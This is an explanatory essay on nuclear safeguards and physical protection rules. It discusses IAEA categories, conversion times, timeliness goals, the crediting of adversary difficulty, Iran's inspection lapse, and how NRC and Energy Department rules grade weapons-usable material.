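# Crediting Adversary Difficulty in Nuclear Safeguards: Assembly Time, Unknown Capability and the Assessment of AI Misuse

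## What does it mean to give credit for an attacker's difficulty?

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or be used in a nuclear explosive. Sites that hold them have guards, barriers, alarms and strict procedures, and a regulator has to decide how much protection is enough. Part of that decision concerns the hard work a thief would still have to do to turn the material into a weapon. If the regulator counts that difficulty as part of the protection, and so requires less protection of other kinds, it is giving *credit* for the difficulty.

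Suppose two stores hold the same mass of plutonium, one as metal and the other diluted in reactor fuel, in heavy assemblies that could not be hidden under a coat. Should the second store be allowed fewer guards?

The usual international scheme requires the same protection by default for plutonium in fuel as for plutonium metal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects peaceful nuclear activity, publishes a table that sorts nuclear material into categories for protection against theft. Two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium is Category I, the class with the strictest protection, whether it is in metal or fuel. But the IAEA admits in its guide to the table that this method can require too much protection in some situations, and it suggests that states also consider obstacles such as dilution. Mixed oxide fuel, a blend of uranium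 and plutonium oxides, typically contains around 7% plutonium, so a thief would have to take roughly fourteen times the weight of the plutonium itself and then do more processing. The owner of a fuel store can therefore try to argue for less protection, but the likely effect of these obstacles should be evaluated and documented before protection is reduced.

### The materials

Fissile material has atoms that neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, which is not fissile, and contains about 0.7% of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and at 20% the uranium counts as highly enriched. Plutonium is very rare in nature, but reactors produce it from uranium-238. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) classes highly enriched uranium and nearly all plutonium as "direct use" material, which can be made into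 a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Mixed oxide fuel is also in this class, so the fuel in the second store is direct use material like the metal, though it is further from being a weapon.

### A state and a thief are different problems

Two systems help keep this material out of weapons, and people often confuse them. In international use, *safeguards* means accounting and inspection to detect a state that diverts its own nuclear material. Guards can't prevent that kind of diversion, because they work for the state that would carry it out. Inspectors count, measure and seal items, and hope to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to react. The rules come from agreements between the IAEA and each state. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept an agreement that covers all the nuclear material in their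 peaceful activities.

*Physical protection* means guards, barriers, alarms and procedures against people who want to steal the material or sabotage the site. Each state writes its own rules for physical protection. The IAEA publishes recommendations (INFCIRC/225), but they are not binding by themselves. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, many national regulators report that their states follow the spirit of the recommendations without following them word for word (NTI, 2025). But Everton, Bayer and Carlson point out in *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* that some bilateral agreements on the supply of nuclear material make INFCIRC/225 legally binding for that material.

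Ek's *Risk-Based Approach for Security Management* (2015) recounts that the IAEA issued its first physical protection recommendations in June 1972, as a supplement to safeguards, and sent them only to those who asked in writing. The concern was that a non-state group might steal material for an improvised nuclear device, a crude nuclear explosive. Some member states objected even to these recommendations because they thought they infringed on their sovereignty. The current recommendations date from 2011, and the IAEA has begun to revise them. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) attributes the revision to new technology, new threats and countries adopting nuclear power for the first time.

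The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the civil rules in the United States. Its main instrument is the *design basis threat*, a description of the adversary that a facility must be able to defeat. The NRC's *Threat Assessment* page lists two, one for sabotage and one for theft of material that could go into a weapon. Most of the analysis behind them is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much skill the NRC assumes a thief has.

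### Where the credit goes

Five stages separate stored nuclear material from a weapon in use: acquisition, conversion, fabrication, assembly and delivery. Guards and fences hinder acquisition. A regulator who gives credit for the difficulty of the later stages is relying on obstacles that people at the site mostly cannot observe and cannot control at all.

A little arithmetic makes the trade visible. Ek writes security risk as a product:

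risk = severity of the consequence × chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

For a stolen-material plot the last term splits in two, the chance of getting the material out and the chance of making a working device once it is out. Suppose a regulator puts that second chance at one in ten. On paper the site could then let theft become ten times easier and leave the risk where it was. If the thieves turn out to have everything they need, the real risk is ten times what the regulator signed off on. (The numbers are invented. Nobody publishes real ones.)

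Giving no credit means setting the chance of making a device to one. Planners already do something similar with another term in the product, the chance that someone attempts an attack. The IAEA notes that this chance is very difficult to quantify and allows planners to assume that an attempt is certain. The result is an upper bound on the risk, which is useful for comparing one set of defences with another.

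### Property, time and skill

Regulators can give credit for a measurable property of the material, for the time an adversary needs, or for skill the adversary presumably lacks. In practice these overlap, but the ways to check them are very different.

**Credit for a property** is the most reliable kind, because a technician can measure mass, isotopes, dilution and radiation level, and an inspector can measure them again. The IAEA's table is based on such properties, and the US attractiveness levels, which grade material by how readily it could be used in a device, also draw on them.

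Even credit for a physical property can depend on an assumption about people. The IAEA table lets a state drop irradiated fuel by one category if the fuel gives off more than 1 gray per hour at a distance of one metre, a dose rate that would, in less than an hour, start to seriously harm anyone handling it. The original reasoning was that the radiation would deter thieves. That assumption was wrong, although the fuel was as radioactive as everyone had said. The IAEA now warns that some adversaries have since shown they will risk death to carry out a mission, so states should consider carefully whether to use the discount at all.

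**Credit for time** can also be tested, up to a point. A site can have its own staff attack a barrier with a given set of tools and measure how long it holds. The result depends on the adversary in the test, because better tools shorten the delay. Ek adds that delay only helps after an alarm has gone off, since a wall that holds for an hour is worth little if nobody knows it is being attacked.

Safeguards also use time, but they consider the time after material has been diverted. The IAEA's conversion time is its estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a nuclear device, excluding transport and assembly. The estimate assumes that the state has already done all its preparation, so inspectors give no credit for the time it would take to learn how to do the work.

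**Credit for missing skill** differs from the other kinds because nothing at the site can be measured to support it. It depends on what attackers can do, and the defender may never have heard of them. Some of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey, and this leaves few traces for an intelligence service to find. The usual evidence is that no known group has shown the ability, but this covers only known groups. When a US utility wanted lighter protection for plutonium fuel at its Catawba reactor, part of the dispute was over how hard the fuel would be to turn into a weapon. That depended partly on the fuel itself, in which the plutonium was dilute, and partly on who was trying.

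This sort of credit can also expire without anyone noticing. The radiation discount expires as irradiated fuel becomes less radioactive over the years, but an engineer can calculate the date in advance, and inspectors will find a corroded fence at their next inspection. If a group recruits one experienced person, however, the credit for its missing skill may no longer be valid that same day, even though nothing at the store has changed.

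Periodic review catches some of this. The NRC reassesses the threat environment every twelve months, and its staff alert the Commission at once if significant information casts doubt on the design basis threats. The IAEA's (2021) guide to threat assessment likewise recommends reconsidering any adversary that a state has ruled out if new information turns up. Both checks depend on new information, so they miss a capability that somebody acquires quietly.

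The IAEA advises officials to ignore a site's existing defences when they decide whether an adversary is capable enough to include in the design basis threat. Otherwise they might leave out an adversary because the present fence would stop it, and the operator might later remove the fence because no adversary in the design basis threat requires one. Giving credit for an adversary's lack of skill can create a similar problem. If a site removes its guards because thieves lack the necessary skill, the thieves may later acquire it, and rebuilding a guard force takes money and time. For new facilities, the IAEA suggests that a state may want to design for a stronger adversary than today's assessment indicates, since later upgrades could be costly.

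### Unknown is not the same as low

In a threat file, "no evidence of capability" can mean two different things. Investigators may know the group well, have watched it fail at much simpler tasks, and have good grounds to call its capability low. Or they may know almost nothing about the group, in which case its capability is *unknown*, and the defender can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

What separates the two is whether the investigators would have seen the capability if it had been there. Say that, before looking, they think there is a 20% chance that a group has the skill. If their sources would spot a skilled group nine times out of ten, and never raise a false alarm, then finding nothing brings the chance down to about 2%. If their sources would spot it only one time in ten, finding nothing leaves the chance at about 18%. It is the same empty file in both cases. (Again, the figures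 are only an illustration.)

The IAEA developed its Safeguards Criteria between 1988 and 1995 to set how often and how thoroughly inspectors check each type of facility. The Criteria start from the premise that a state's ability to convert diverted material into weapon-usable form "cannot be ruled out". Inspectors therefore do not have to show that a state has this ability, and a state gains nothing by claiming to lack it. This presumption has since softened somewhat, as the IAEA now draws up an approach for each state and considers the state's technical capabilities among other factors.

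IAEA guidance on physical protection places the burden of justification on whoever wants the reduction. Under the guidance, a state may drop an adversary whose capabilities are too low, but it should be cautious about doing so and should document its reasons. Credible capabilities should stay in the assessment even if nobody has demonstrated them. The guidance covers all capabilities, including vehicles and weapons, so it applies to the skill to build a device only by extension, but the reasoning carries over well enough. The IAEA takes a similar approach when a state wants a reduction for diluted material, asking the state to evaluate first and document the evaluation before making the reduction.

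Nobody can meet that burden of proof when a group's capability is unknown. The outcome then depends on what the state assumes without proof. The IAEA says that a state may, as a matter of prudence, include threats about which it has little or no intelligence, but does not say that it must. It also accepts that weighing costs against benefits might lead a state to lower the capabilities it assumes.

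That last allowance is reasonable, since no country can guard everything against everyone. But when officials save money by assuming a less capable adversary, they accept a risk without learning anything new about the adversary. If the file records only the lower figure, later readers will probably think the capability was judged to be low, when it was actually unknown and a higher one was too expensive to guard against.

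## How much time do international inspectors assume a state needs?

The IAEA assumes that a state has already finished its preparations, so its conversion times cover only the work on the nuclear material. They range from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. These times and a list of threshold amounts help determine how often inspectors return to a site.

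### Amounts and times

The threshold is the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material for which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so a batch enriched to 50% would have to weigh 50 kilograms to reach it. For uranium enriched below 20% it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA puts the equivalent for natural uranium at ten tonnes.

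These amounts allow for material lost in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses (a critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction). They also differ from the thresholds that set how strongly material must be guarded. Two kilograms of plutonium put a store in Category I, but that is a quarter of a significant quantity.

The IAEA also uses *detection time*, roughly how long inspectors have to notice that something is wrong. It derived its *timeliness goals*, the target times for detecting a diversion, from conversion time and detection time. The conversion times in the table come from the 2022 glossary. The timeliness goals appear in the glossary's 2001 edition and are unchanged in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which its Director General wrote for the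 governing board.

| Material the state starts with | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures, including mixed oxide fuel | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

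On this scale, mixed oxide fuel takes at most about two weeks longer than plutonium metal, and the goal is the same for both. Diluting plutonium in fuel may cause serious trouble for a thief, but the IAEA does not expect it to delay a well-prepared state for long.

The goals apply to what the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in one action. A state could also take small amounts over many months, and inspectors look for that mainly by comparing the accounts with their own measurements. The IAEA also sets a probability of detection, which is 90%, 50% or 20% depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection, so a goal of one month doesn't mean that inspectors are certain to notice a diversion within a month.

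In *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), the Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for the US Congress, doubted that accounting alone could reliably show a bomb's worth of plutonium missing over a year from a very large reprocessing plant, where operators separate plutonium from spent fuel. Small errors in measuring a huge flow add up to a large amount of plutonium. Cameras and seals help, the office wrote, but how much they help is very difficult to quantify.

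The amounts and conversion times are the same in the 2001 and 2022 glossaries, but some related definitions changed. In 2001 the IAEA defined detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. It was supposed to roughly match conversion time, except in states where the IAEA had concluded that there was no hidden nuclear activity. In 2022 the IAEA redefined detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a state's path to weapons material. This estimate can differ between states. The 2022 chapter on safeguards concepts also has no separate entry for the three numerical goals, though it still ties conversion time to the requirements for timely detection under the Safeguards Criteria.

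### A state that has already done everything else

When the IAEA sets conversion times, it assumes that the state has all the conversion and manufacturing facilities it needs, has tested its processes, and has already made, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. In 2001 these assumptions were part of the definition of detection time, and the IAEA could set them aside for a state with a clean record. They are now part of the definition of conversion time, with no exceptions.

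Two countries could hold the same amount of plutonium metal under IAEA seal, but one might have a secret workshop and a trained team while the other would need years to get them. The IAEA's estimate is seven to ten days for both, so it makes no allowance for the years the second country would need.

The estimate of seven to ten days leaves out transport and assembly, so it is not the full time needed to build a bomb. If a state's engineers would need another month for assembly, the IAEA does not add that month to the estimate or ease its inspections because of it.

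It is reasonable to end the time estimate before assembly. Inspectors count and measure nuclear material, which they can no longer do once it has reached a secret site. Assembly could happen anywhere and need not show up in the material accounts.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, before 1991 member states had implicitly asked the IAEA to make sure nobody was misusing *known* sites. Inspectors who visited only declared sites couldn't tell whether a state had a secret workshop elsewhere, so they could hardly assume it had none. The Gulf War then revealed that Iraq had been running a large covert weapons programme alongside its declared activities.

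The assumptions are surely false for most countries, which have no secret workshop and have tested nothing. These countries receive more inspections than their real abilities would justify. The advantage is that the inspection schedule does not depend on guessing which countries are ready to build a weapon. The assumptions describe a well-prepared state, so they are not evidence of what a non-state group could do.

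### Provisional since 1977

The standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the IAEA to "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" but does not define "timely" or "significant". The IAEA asked a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, to define both terms.

Thomas Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, recounts the history in a conference paper, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005). The IAEA's advisory group worked on the problem for several years and decided that it needed numbers for four things: the amount of material, the time to detection, the probability of detection and the rate of false alarms. It submitted its values in 1977, calling them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating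 inspections rather than requirements, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

Larrimore, a retired official who joined the IAEA's safeguards department in 1985, writes in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the IAEA kept the provisional guidelines' timeliness goals for forty years with one change, which concerned spent fuel.

The Safeguards Criteria probably helped to make them harder to change. Larrimore was technical secretary of the project that wrote the Criteria. The project began after a new head of safeguards arrived in 1987 and wanted inspections to be more consistent around the world. The Criteria achieved that, but the IAEA later admitted that the work had become more about completing a list of activities than achieving their purpose. The list did not state the objectives behind the activities.

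### Cochran's two complaints

The first row of the table looks odd because the IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into finished components in seven to ten days, yet it aims to detect missing metal within a month.

Cochran called the one-month detection goal puzzling because, with visits a month apart, components made from diverted metal could be about three weeks old before an inspector noticed that the metal was gone. He accepted the conversion time, which he checked against the American record from 1945. He estimated that the wartime laboratory made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. That is only one case, from a programme with enormous resources, but it is a fair comparison for an estimate that assumes everything else is ready.

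Similarly, for compounds and mixed oxide fuel, he thought the lower end of the range, about a week, was right and the upper end, three weeks, was unnecessarily generous. A month is longer than any cautious estimate of the conversion time. For irradiated fuel, he argued that a state that already runs a reprocessing plant should not be assigned the longer conversion time, because it could start from plutonium the plant has already separated.

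Cochran also thought the threshold amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were too high, and that lowering them substantially could affect the conversion times. He noted that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the IAEA was short of money and member states resisted.

Cochran's second, more fundamental complaint is that detection is only useful if somebody can act on it. IAEA staff have to write a report for the Board of Governors, the Board has to take it to the UN Security Council, and governments then have to put enough pressure on the state to make it stop. Cochran thought neither ten days nor a month was nearly enough for this.

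More inspections could speed up detection, but they wouldn't lengthen the time a state needs to make weapon components. Even if inspectors watched plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal around the clock and raised the alarm within an hour, governments would have seven to ten days before the components were finished, by the IAEA's estimate. They would probably have some extra time while the state moved the material and assembled the weapon, but the IAEA doesn't estimate how much, so diplomats can't plan on it.

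### What inspectors do about the gap

The closest thing to a reply is the IAEA's current practice, which no longer relies only on visits at regular intervals. By the end of 2013, the IAEA had 278 remote monitoring systems at 123 facilities in 22 states, sending data from cameras and radiation detectors to its headquarters. It was also carrying out short-notice inspections at 46 facilities and had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50.

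Unannounced visits help even when they are no more frequent than scheduled ones. If inspectors always come on the first of the month, a state can start right after a visit and know that no one will come for the next ten days. If they come at random, once a month on average, the chance of a visit in any ten days is a little under 30%. That isn't high, but the state can't plan around it. Remote monitoring should do better still because it can show a problem between visits, though it needs the state's cooperation and equipment that keeps working.

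So the IAEA can answer much of the first complaint. Its detection goal is one month, but inspectors may notice much sooner at a well-monitored site.

Its answer to the complaint about diplomacy is to look for warning signs earlier. The conversion times leave out the time a state needs to build its secret facilities, which can be years. If inspectors find these facilities before any material goes missing, governments gain far more time than they would from more frequent inspections. Larrimore describes the principal goal of safeguards as "early warning" to the Board, and lists the tools the IAEA has acquired for this, including environmental samples, commercial satellite images and systematic searches of open sources.

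Larrimore also admits that this raises tough questions about how often the IAEA should look for hidden activities and how much activity is significant, whereas for diverted material it has an amount and a deadline. He asks whether there is even a legal basis that governments would support for setting such timely detection goals.

Early warning also fails if inspectors miss the preparations, as the default assumptions suppose. The state then has its metal and workshop ready and about a week's work left, and nothing in IAEA practice gives diplomats enough time. The IAEA would have to rely on deterring the state with the prospect of detection, an effect it calls "essentially non-quantifiable". The Office of Technology Assessment said in 1995 that safeguards alone cannot prevent a state from developing nuclear weapons. A state could even build up a stock of material openly and then withdraw from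 safeguards.

### When a state gets more time

The conversion times never vary, but the IAEA relaxes its inspections for some states. The most important condition for this is the *broader conclusion*, the IAEA's finding that all the nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities.

A state can get this finding only if it has accepted an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA then evaluates everything it knows about the state and must find no indication that the state has diverted declared material, has secretly produced or processed material at declared sites, or has undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The IAEA first reached this conclusion for a state in 1999, and it reconsiders each state's conclusion every year.

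Much wider access for inspectors led to the only change in the timeliness goals in the forty years Larrimore covers. For states with the broader conclusion, the goal for spent fuel at reactors went from three months to one year. According to Larrimore, the reason was that inspectors would probably detect secret preparations for reprocessing. Spent fuel is of little use to a weapons programme without a reprocessing plant, and with this access the IAEA felt able to say that a secret plant was unlikely.

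This is credit for a missing capability, which the default assumptions do not allow. To earn it, the state has to give inspectors enough access that they would have a fair chance of finding a reprocessing plant if there were one. It is not enough that nobody has ever seen the state reprocess anything. By Larrimore's account, the IAEA kept the one-month goal for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A state with those materials would not need a reprocessing plant, so there would be less for inspectors to find.

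The IAEA has since developed inspection plans for individual states, which it calls *state-level approaches*. The first dates from 2001, and by 2014 there were 53, all for states with the broader conclusion. The IAEA planned to write them eventually for every state with a safeguards agreement.

For a state under comprehensive safeguards, which cover all its peaceful nuclear material, the plan starts with an acquisition path analysis. Analysts work out the technically plausible routes by which the state could get one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal, given its facilities and know-how. They break each route into steps, set an objective for detecting each step, and rank the objectives. The ranking affects how often inspectors visit and how much they check.

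Cooley and Moran write in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* that the IAEA estimates how long the state would need for each step and for the whole route. It draws on the state's own reports, other countries' declarations of what they have sold it, and sources such as scientific publications. If a country could build centrifuges, the IAEA might pay closer attention to its imports and production of the uranium compound they use. A country with no relevant industry would presumably need longer, which would give inspectors more time to notice.

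Like conversion time, the analysis covers only the steps up to producing the metal. The IAEA says the analysis focuses on nuclear material, not weaponization, and involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow any of the routes. A state therefore gets no credit for seeming peaceful or for having nobody who could design or assemble a device.

For the states it knows least about, the IAEA still mostly keeps its default assumption that the state has the capability. In 2014 it said that for states without the broader conclusion, activities based on the Safeguards Criteria would remain the primary basis for inspecting declared sites, even after those states had their own plans.

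### Is it fair to treat states differently?

Under the old Criteria, two countries with the same type of reactor and fuel could expect much the same inspections. Under state-level approaches, their inspections might differ, partly because of judgements that IAEA staff make in internal documents. A government could reasonably worry that politics would influence those judgements, or that it would face more inspections because its engineers were skilled.

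Several member states questioned the concept when it came before the Board in September 2013. The Director General held six technical meetings and then, in 2014, produced a long supplementary report that repeatedly discusses non-discrimination.

The IAEA's answer is that it applies the same procedure to every state with the same type of agreement, and that different facts then produce different plans. It may consider only six factors. These are:

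- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its accounting system for nuclear material
- whether particular inspection methods are workable there
- how well the state and the IAEA cooperate
- the IAEA's past experience in the state

The list is exhaustive, and the IAEA says that it excludes political considerations. A committee reviews each new approach, and the state has a say in how inspectors carry it out in the field. The plans create no new legal obligations, and the IAEA says it does not aim to shift inspections from one group of states to another. Larrimore recalls that "differentiation without discrimination" was a slogan during the planning years.

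This is a fairly convincing defence of the procedure. Equal schedules never had equal effects anyway, since states with large nuclear programmes had long complained of too many inspections. But the factors leave more room for judgement than the word "objective" suggests. Cooley and Moran, who support the approach, considered scoring states on them and concluded that the general characteristics could not be meaningfully quantified, although some elements could have performance indicators. If nobody can quantify a state's technical capability, two careful analysts may well disagree about it, and the state will have trouble showing which is right.

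A lack of capability is also the hardest of the six to verify. Although inspectors can confirm that a state has a plant, they can never quite confirm that it has none, or that it couldn't build one quickly. The IAEA manages this by requiring wide access before it draws the broader conclusion and by reviewing that conclusion every year. A state that refuses the access stays closer to the default, and it has little basis for calling this discrimination because the additional protocol is open to every state.

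### Iran: seventeen months against a goal of one

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. That was far more often than a one-month goal requires, and it gave them a good chance of noticing missing material within the conversion time.

The access ended abruptly. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the IAEA stopped its verification work, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared that agreement over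 in November. This chronology is in the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

A second war began on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Inspectors got into the Bushehr power plant that month but have had no access to any other facility. In the November report, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. That is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything. Iran has long denied wanting a bomb, and it has ruled out a return to regular monitoring "under the present circumstances".

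The material that the IAEA cannot verify includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. This highly enriched uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. A bomb designer would want enrichment closer to 90%, but the IAEA already treats it as direct use material, so the timeliness goal is one month. The IAEA had stopped its verification work seventeen months before the date of the report.

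How close Iran is to a weapon depends on whether one means breakout time or the time to build a weapon. *Breakout time* usually means the time to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first device, which can be short for a state with working centrifuges and a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The time to *build* a weapon also includes making the metal components, obtaining working non-nuclear parts and assembling the device, and a weapon for a missile needs further work. A forecast of weeks and a forecast of a year or more can both be right about the same country at the same time if one is about material and the other about a weapon. The IAEA's conversion time differs from both because it starts with material the state already has and ends before assembly.

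Any estimate of Iran's breakout time made in 2026 has to assume how much of its uranium Iran can still get at and how many of its centrifuges still run, because inspectors can confirm neither. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to see it the next day, when the bombing started. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, citing Reuters, that nobody has ever inspected the plant and that the IAEA has not confirmed exactly where it is. An estimate of the time to build a weapon needs the same assumptions, plus a judgement of how far Iran has got with the weapon's other parts, which the IAEA's path analysis does not cover even in normal times.

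The Safeguards Criteria make no allowance for unverified damage, and the detection goal for Iran's highly enriched uranium is still one month. President Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. If so, Iran would need much longer than the IAEA's tables imply, because the tables assume that every necessary facility exists. The bombing may well have destroyed a good deal, but inspectors have not been allowed in to check, and the Business Times notes that there is little evidence of what Iran is doing at present.

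## Why do US rules protect some weapons-usable material less than other material?

The NRC categorizes civil sites mainly by how many grams of fissile material they hold, and its formula for adding up the grams leaves out form and purity. But its rules allow less protection for some material on other grounds. Uranium enriched to just under 20% never counts towards the strictest category, and intensely radioactive material is exempt from most of the theft rules. The Energy Department, which writes the rules for its own nuclear sites, also requires less protection for dilute or impure material.

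### Adding up the grams

A site is in Category I if it holds at least 5,000 grams by this formula:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts only in uranium enriched to 20% or more. Reactors can make uranium-233, another fissile isotope, from thorium.

Two kilograms of plutonium come to 2,000 × 2.5 = 5,000, which is exactly the Category I threshold. One gram less gives 4,997.5 and puts the store in Category II. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 5 kilograms of uranium-235, which could be 25 kilograms of uranium at 20% enrichment or about 5.6 kilograms at 90%. The factor of 2.5 puts plutonium and uranium-235 on the same scale, so the NRC can add them together. A store with 1 kilogram of plutonium and 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 is below both individual thresholds, but its total is 5,000, so it is in Category I.

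A tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75% contains 197.5 kilograms of uranium-235, but its total under the formula is zero. A separate rule puts it in Category II because it holds more than 10 kilograms of uranium-235 at an enrichment between 10% and 20%, but no amount of uranium at this enrichment can be Category I.

The rules have an odd effect near the 20% enrichment threshold. A 25-kilogram batch of uranium enriched to 20% is Category I, but the same amount enriched to 19.9% is Category III, even though it contains only 25 grams less uranium-235.

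A material's category significantly affects the cost of guarding it. *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security* (Horowitz, 2025), a Sandia National Laboratories report, notes that the Category I requirements are generally much stricter than the others, for example on armed response and vetting people with access.

The IAEA's recommended table has the same thresholds as the US rules. Category I starts at 2 kilograms for plutonium or uranium-233 and at 5 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, while uranium enriched to less than 20% never goes above Category II. The IAEA also lets states take dilution into account, but the NRC's formula has no term for it. An owner of dilute plutonium who wants lighter protection therefore has to ask for an exemption, as the owner of the Catawba reactor did.

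### Grading by form and purity

The Energy Department does account for dilution. Its standard gives every material an *attractiveness level* from A to E, and a material's category depends on both its level and its amount.

| Level | Material | Highest category it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Weapons and test devices, whole or partly assembled | I |
| B | Pure material that is usable almost as it is | I |
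| C | High-grade material that is easy to convert to metal | I |
| D | Low-grade material that takes longer or more complex work to convert | II |
| E | All other material the department accounts for | None of the three |

The NRC and the Energy Department classify mixed oxide fuel very differently. Under the NRC's formula, about 29 kilograms of fuel at 7% plutonium is Category I because it contains 2 kilograms of plutonium. The Energy Department classifies a solid with between 0.1% and 10% plutonium by weight as Level D, which can't go above Category II regardless of quantity.

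The threshold amounts also differ. According to Horowitz, a plutonium solution at Level C becomes Category I at 6 kilograms of plutonium, three times the NRC's threshold. Material with less than 20% uranium-235 by weight is Level E, the bottom of the department's scale, whatever its enrichment. Uranium enriched to 19.75% is therefore always Level E, while the NRC would put a large batch in Category II.

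A site can also argue that an item belongs at a lower level, for example because of its weight. The weight may count as a mitigating factor if nobody could remove the item without special tools and the site keeps those tools locked up and alarmed. The weight is easy to check, but the argument also assumes that thieves would depend on the site's tools, or that bringing their own would slow them down or give them away.

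The department's scale describes the material better than the NRC's formula does, since a kilogram of plutonium metal is closer to a weapon than a kilogram spread through a tonne of waste. But the definitions of Levels C and D refer to how long and complex the processing would be, which depends partly on who does it. Whoever chose the standard's percentages had to judge this so that staff wouldn't have to judge it each time.

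### The same material under two guard forces

In *Nuclear Security* (2007), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared how the NRC and the Energy Department protect Category I material. The NRC's licensees mostly hold this material under contract for the Energy Department, but GAO found that the two agencies' requirements differed, because each had written its own design basis threat.

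The rules differed partly because the Energy Department and the NRC disagreed over intelligence. US intelligence and security agencies had produced the Postulated Threat, most recently in 2003, to identify the most likely threats to sites with this material. The Energy Department used it as a key source. The NRC had helped to write it but believed that it did not apply to commercial facilities. GAO also found that since September 2001 the Energy Department and the NRC had not fully shared classified information about how someone might misuse the material, although they had done so before.

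The NRC had also limited its design basis threat to what it thought a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. It considered the federal government, together with state and local governments, responsible for anything beyond that.

The NRC set a ceiling based on what private guards can do and assigned the rest of the risk to others. This differs from the other reductions because it depends neither on the material nor on a claim that attackers are weak. It is partly reasonable, since a company can't be expected to fight an army, but the adequacy of the total protection then depends on other forces arriving in time. The Energy Department holds similar material and did not adopt the same ceiling, so the NRC's ceiling was a choice.

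The two guard forces also had different legal powers. Unlike Energy Department sites, NRC licensees in 2007 could not acquire fully automatic weapons, and they did not have the same authority to use deadly force to protect the material. The NRC was working on regulations to allow automatic weapons and expected to finish in another one to two years, but it did not issue the final rule until March 2023.

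### Radiation as a guard

The IAEA allows irradiated fuel to be protected at one category lower if its dose rate is above 1 gray per hour at one metre. The NRC's domestic rules go further. They exempt the licensee from all the usual theft requirements if the dose rate is above the same threshold and the nuclear material is not readily separable from the radioactive material around it, although rules against sabotage may still apply.

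The IAEA's warning about attackers who are willing to die applies here too, but how much it matters depends on whether the radiation is supposed to deter thieves or disable them before they can finish. Deterrence only works on thieves who want to live, while a high enough dose will disable anyone if the theft takes long enough.

Radiation at the threshold of 1 gray per hour can frighten thieves but not quickly incapacitate them. NRC staff concluded in 2015 that it would probably not provide enough security, because an attacker might complete the theft before the radiation took effect. Horowitz also cites 2005 work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that put the dose rate needed to incapacitate someone quickly at about a hundred times the threshold. The NRC staff proposed raising the threshold to 50 grays per hour. Only material above that would still count as "self-protecting" and need no protection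 against theft.

The Energy Department is more demanding. A site that wants credit for radiation must list the tasks a thief would have to carry out, estimate how long they would take, and show whether the radiation would incapacitate the thief first. The estimate still depends on an assumption about the thief, because a better-equipped team would be quicker. But it can be tested by timing someone doing the tasks, unlike a guess about whether the thief is afraid of dying.

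The higher threshold never became a rule. NRC staff still listed it among the options they presented in 2022. The NRC (2026) has since proposed a broad rewrite of its security rules that keeps the exemption at 1 gray per hour, eleven years after its own staff doubted that figure.

### Uranium just below 20%

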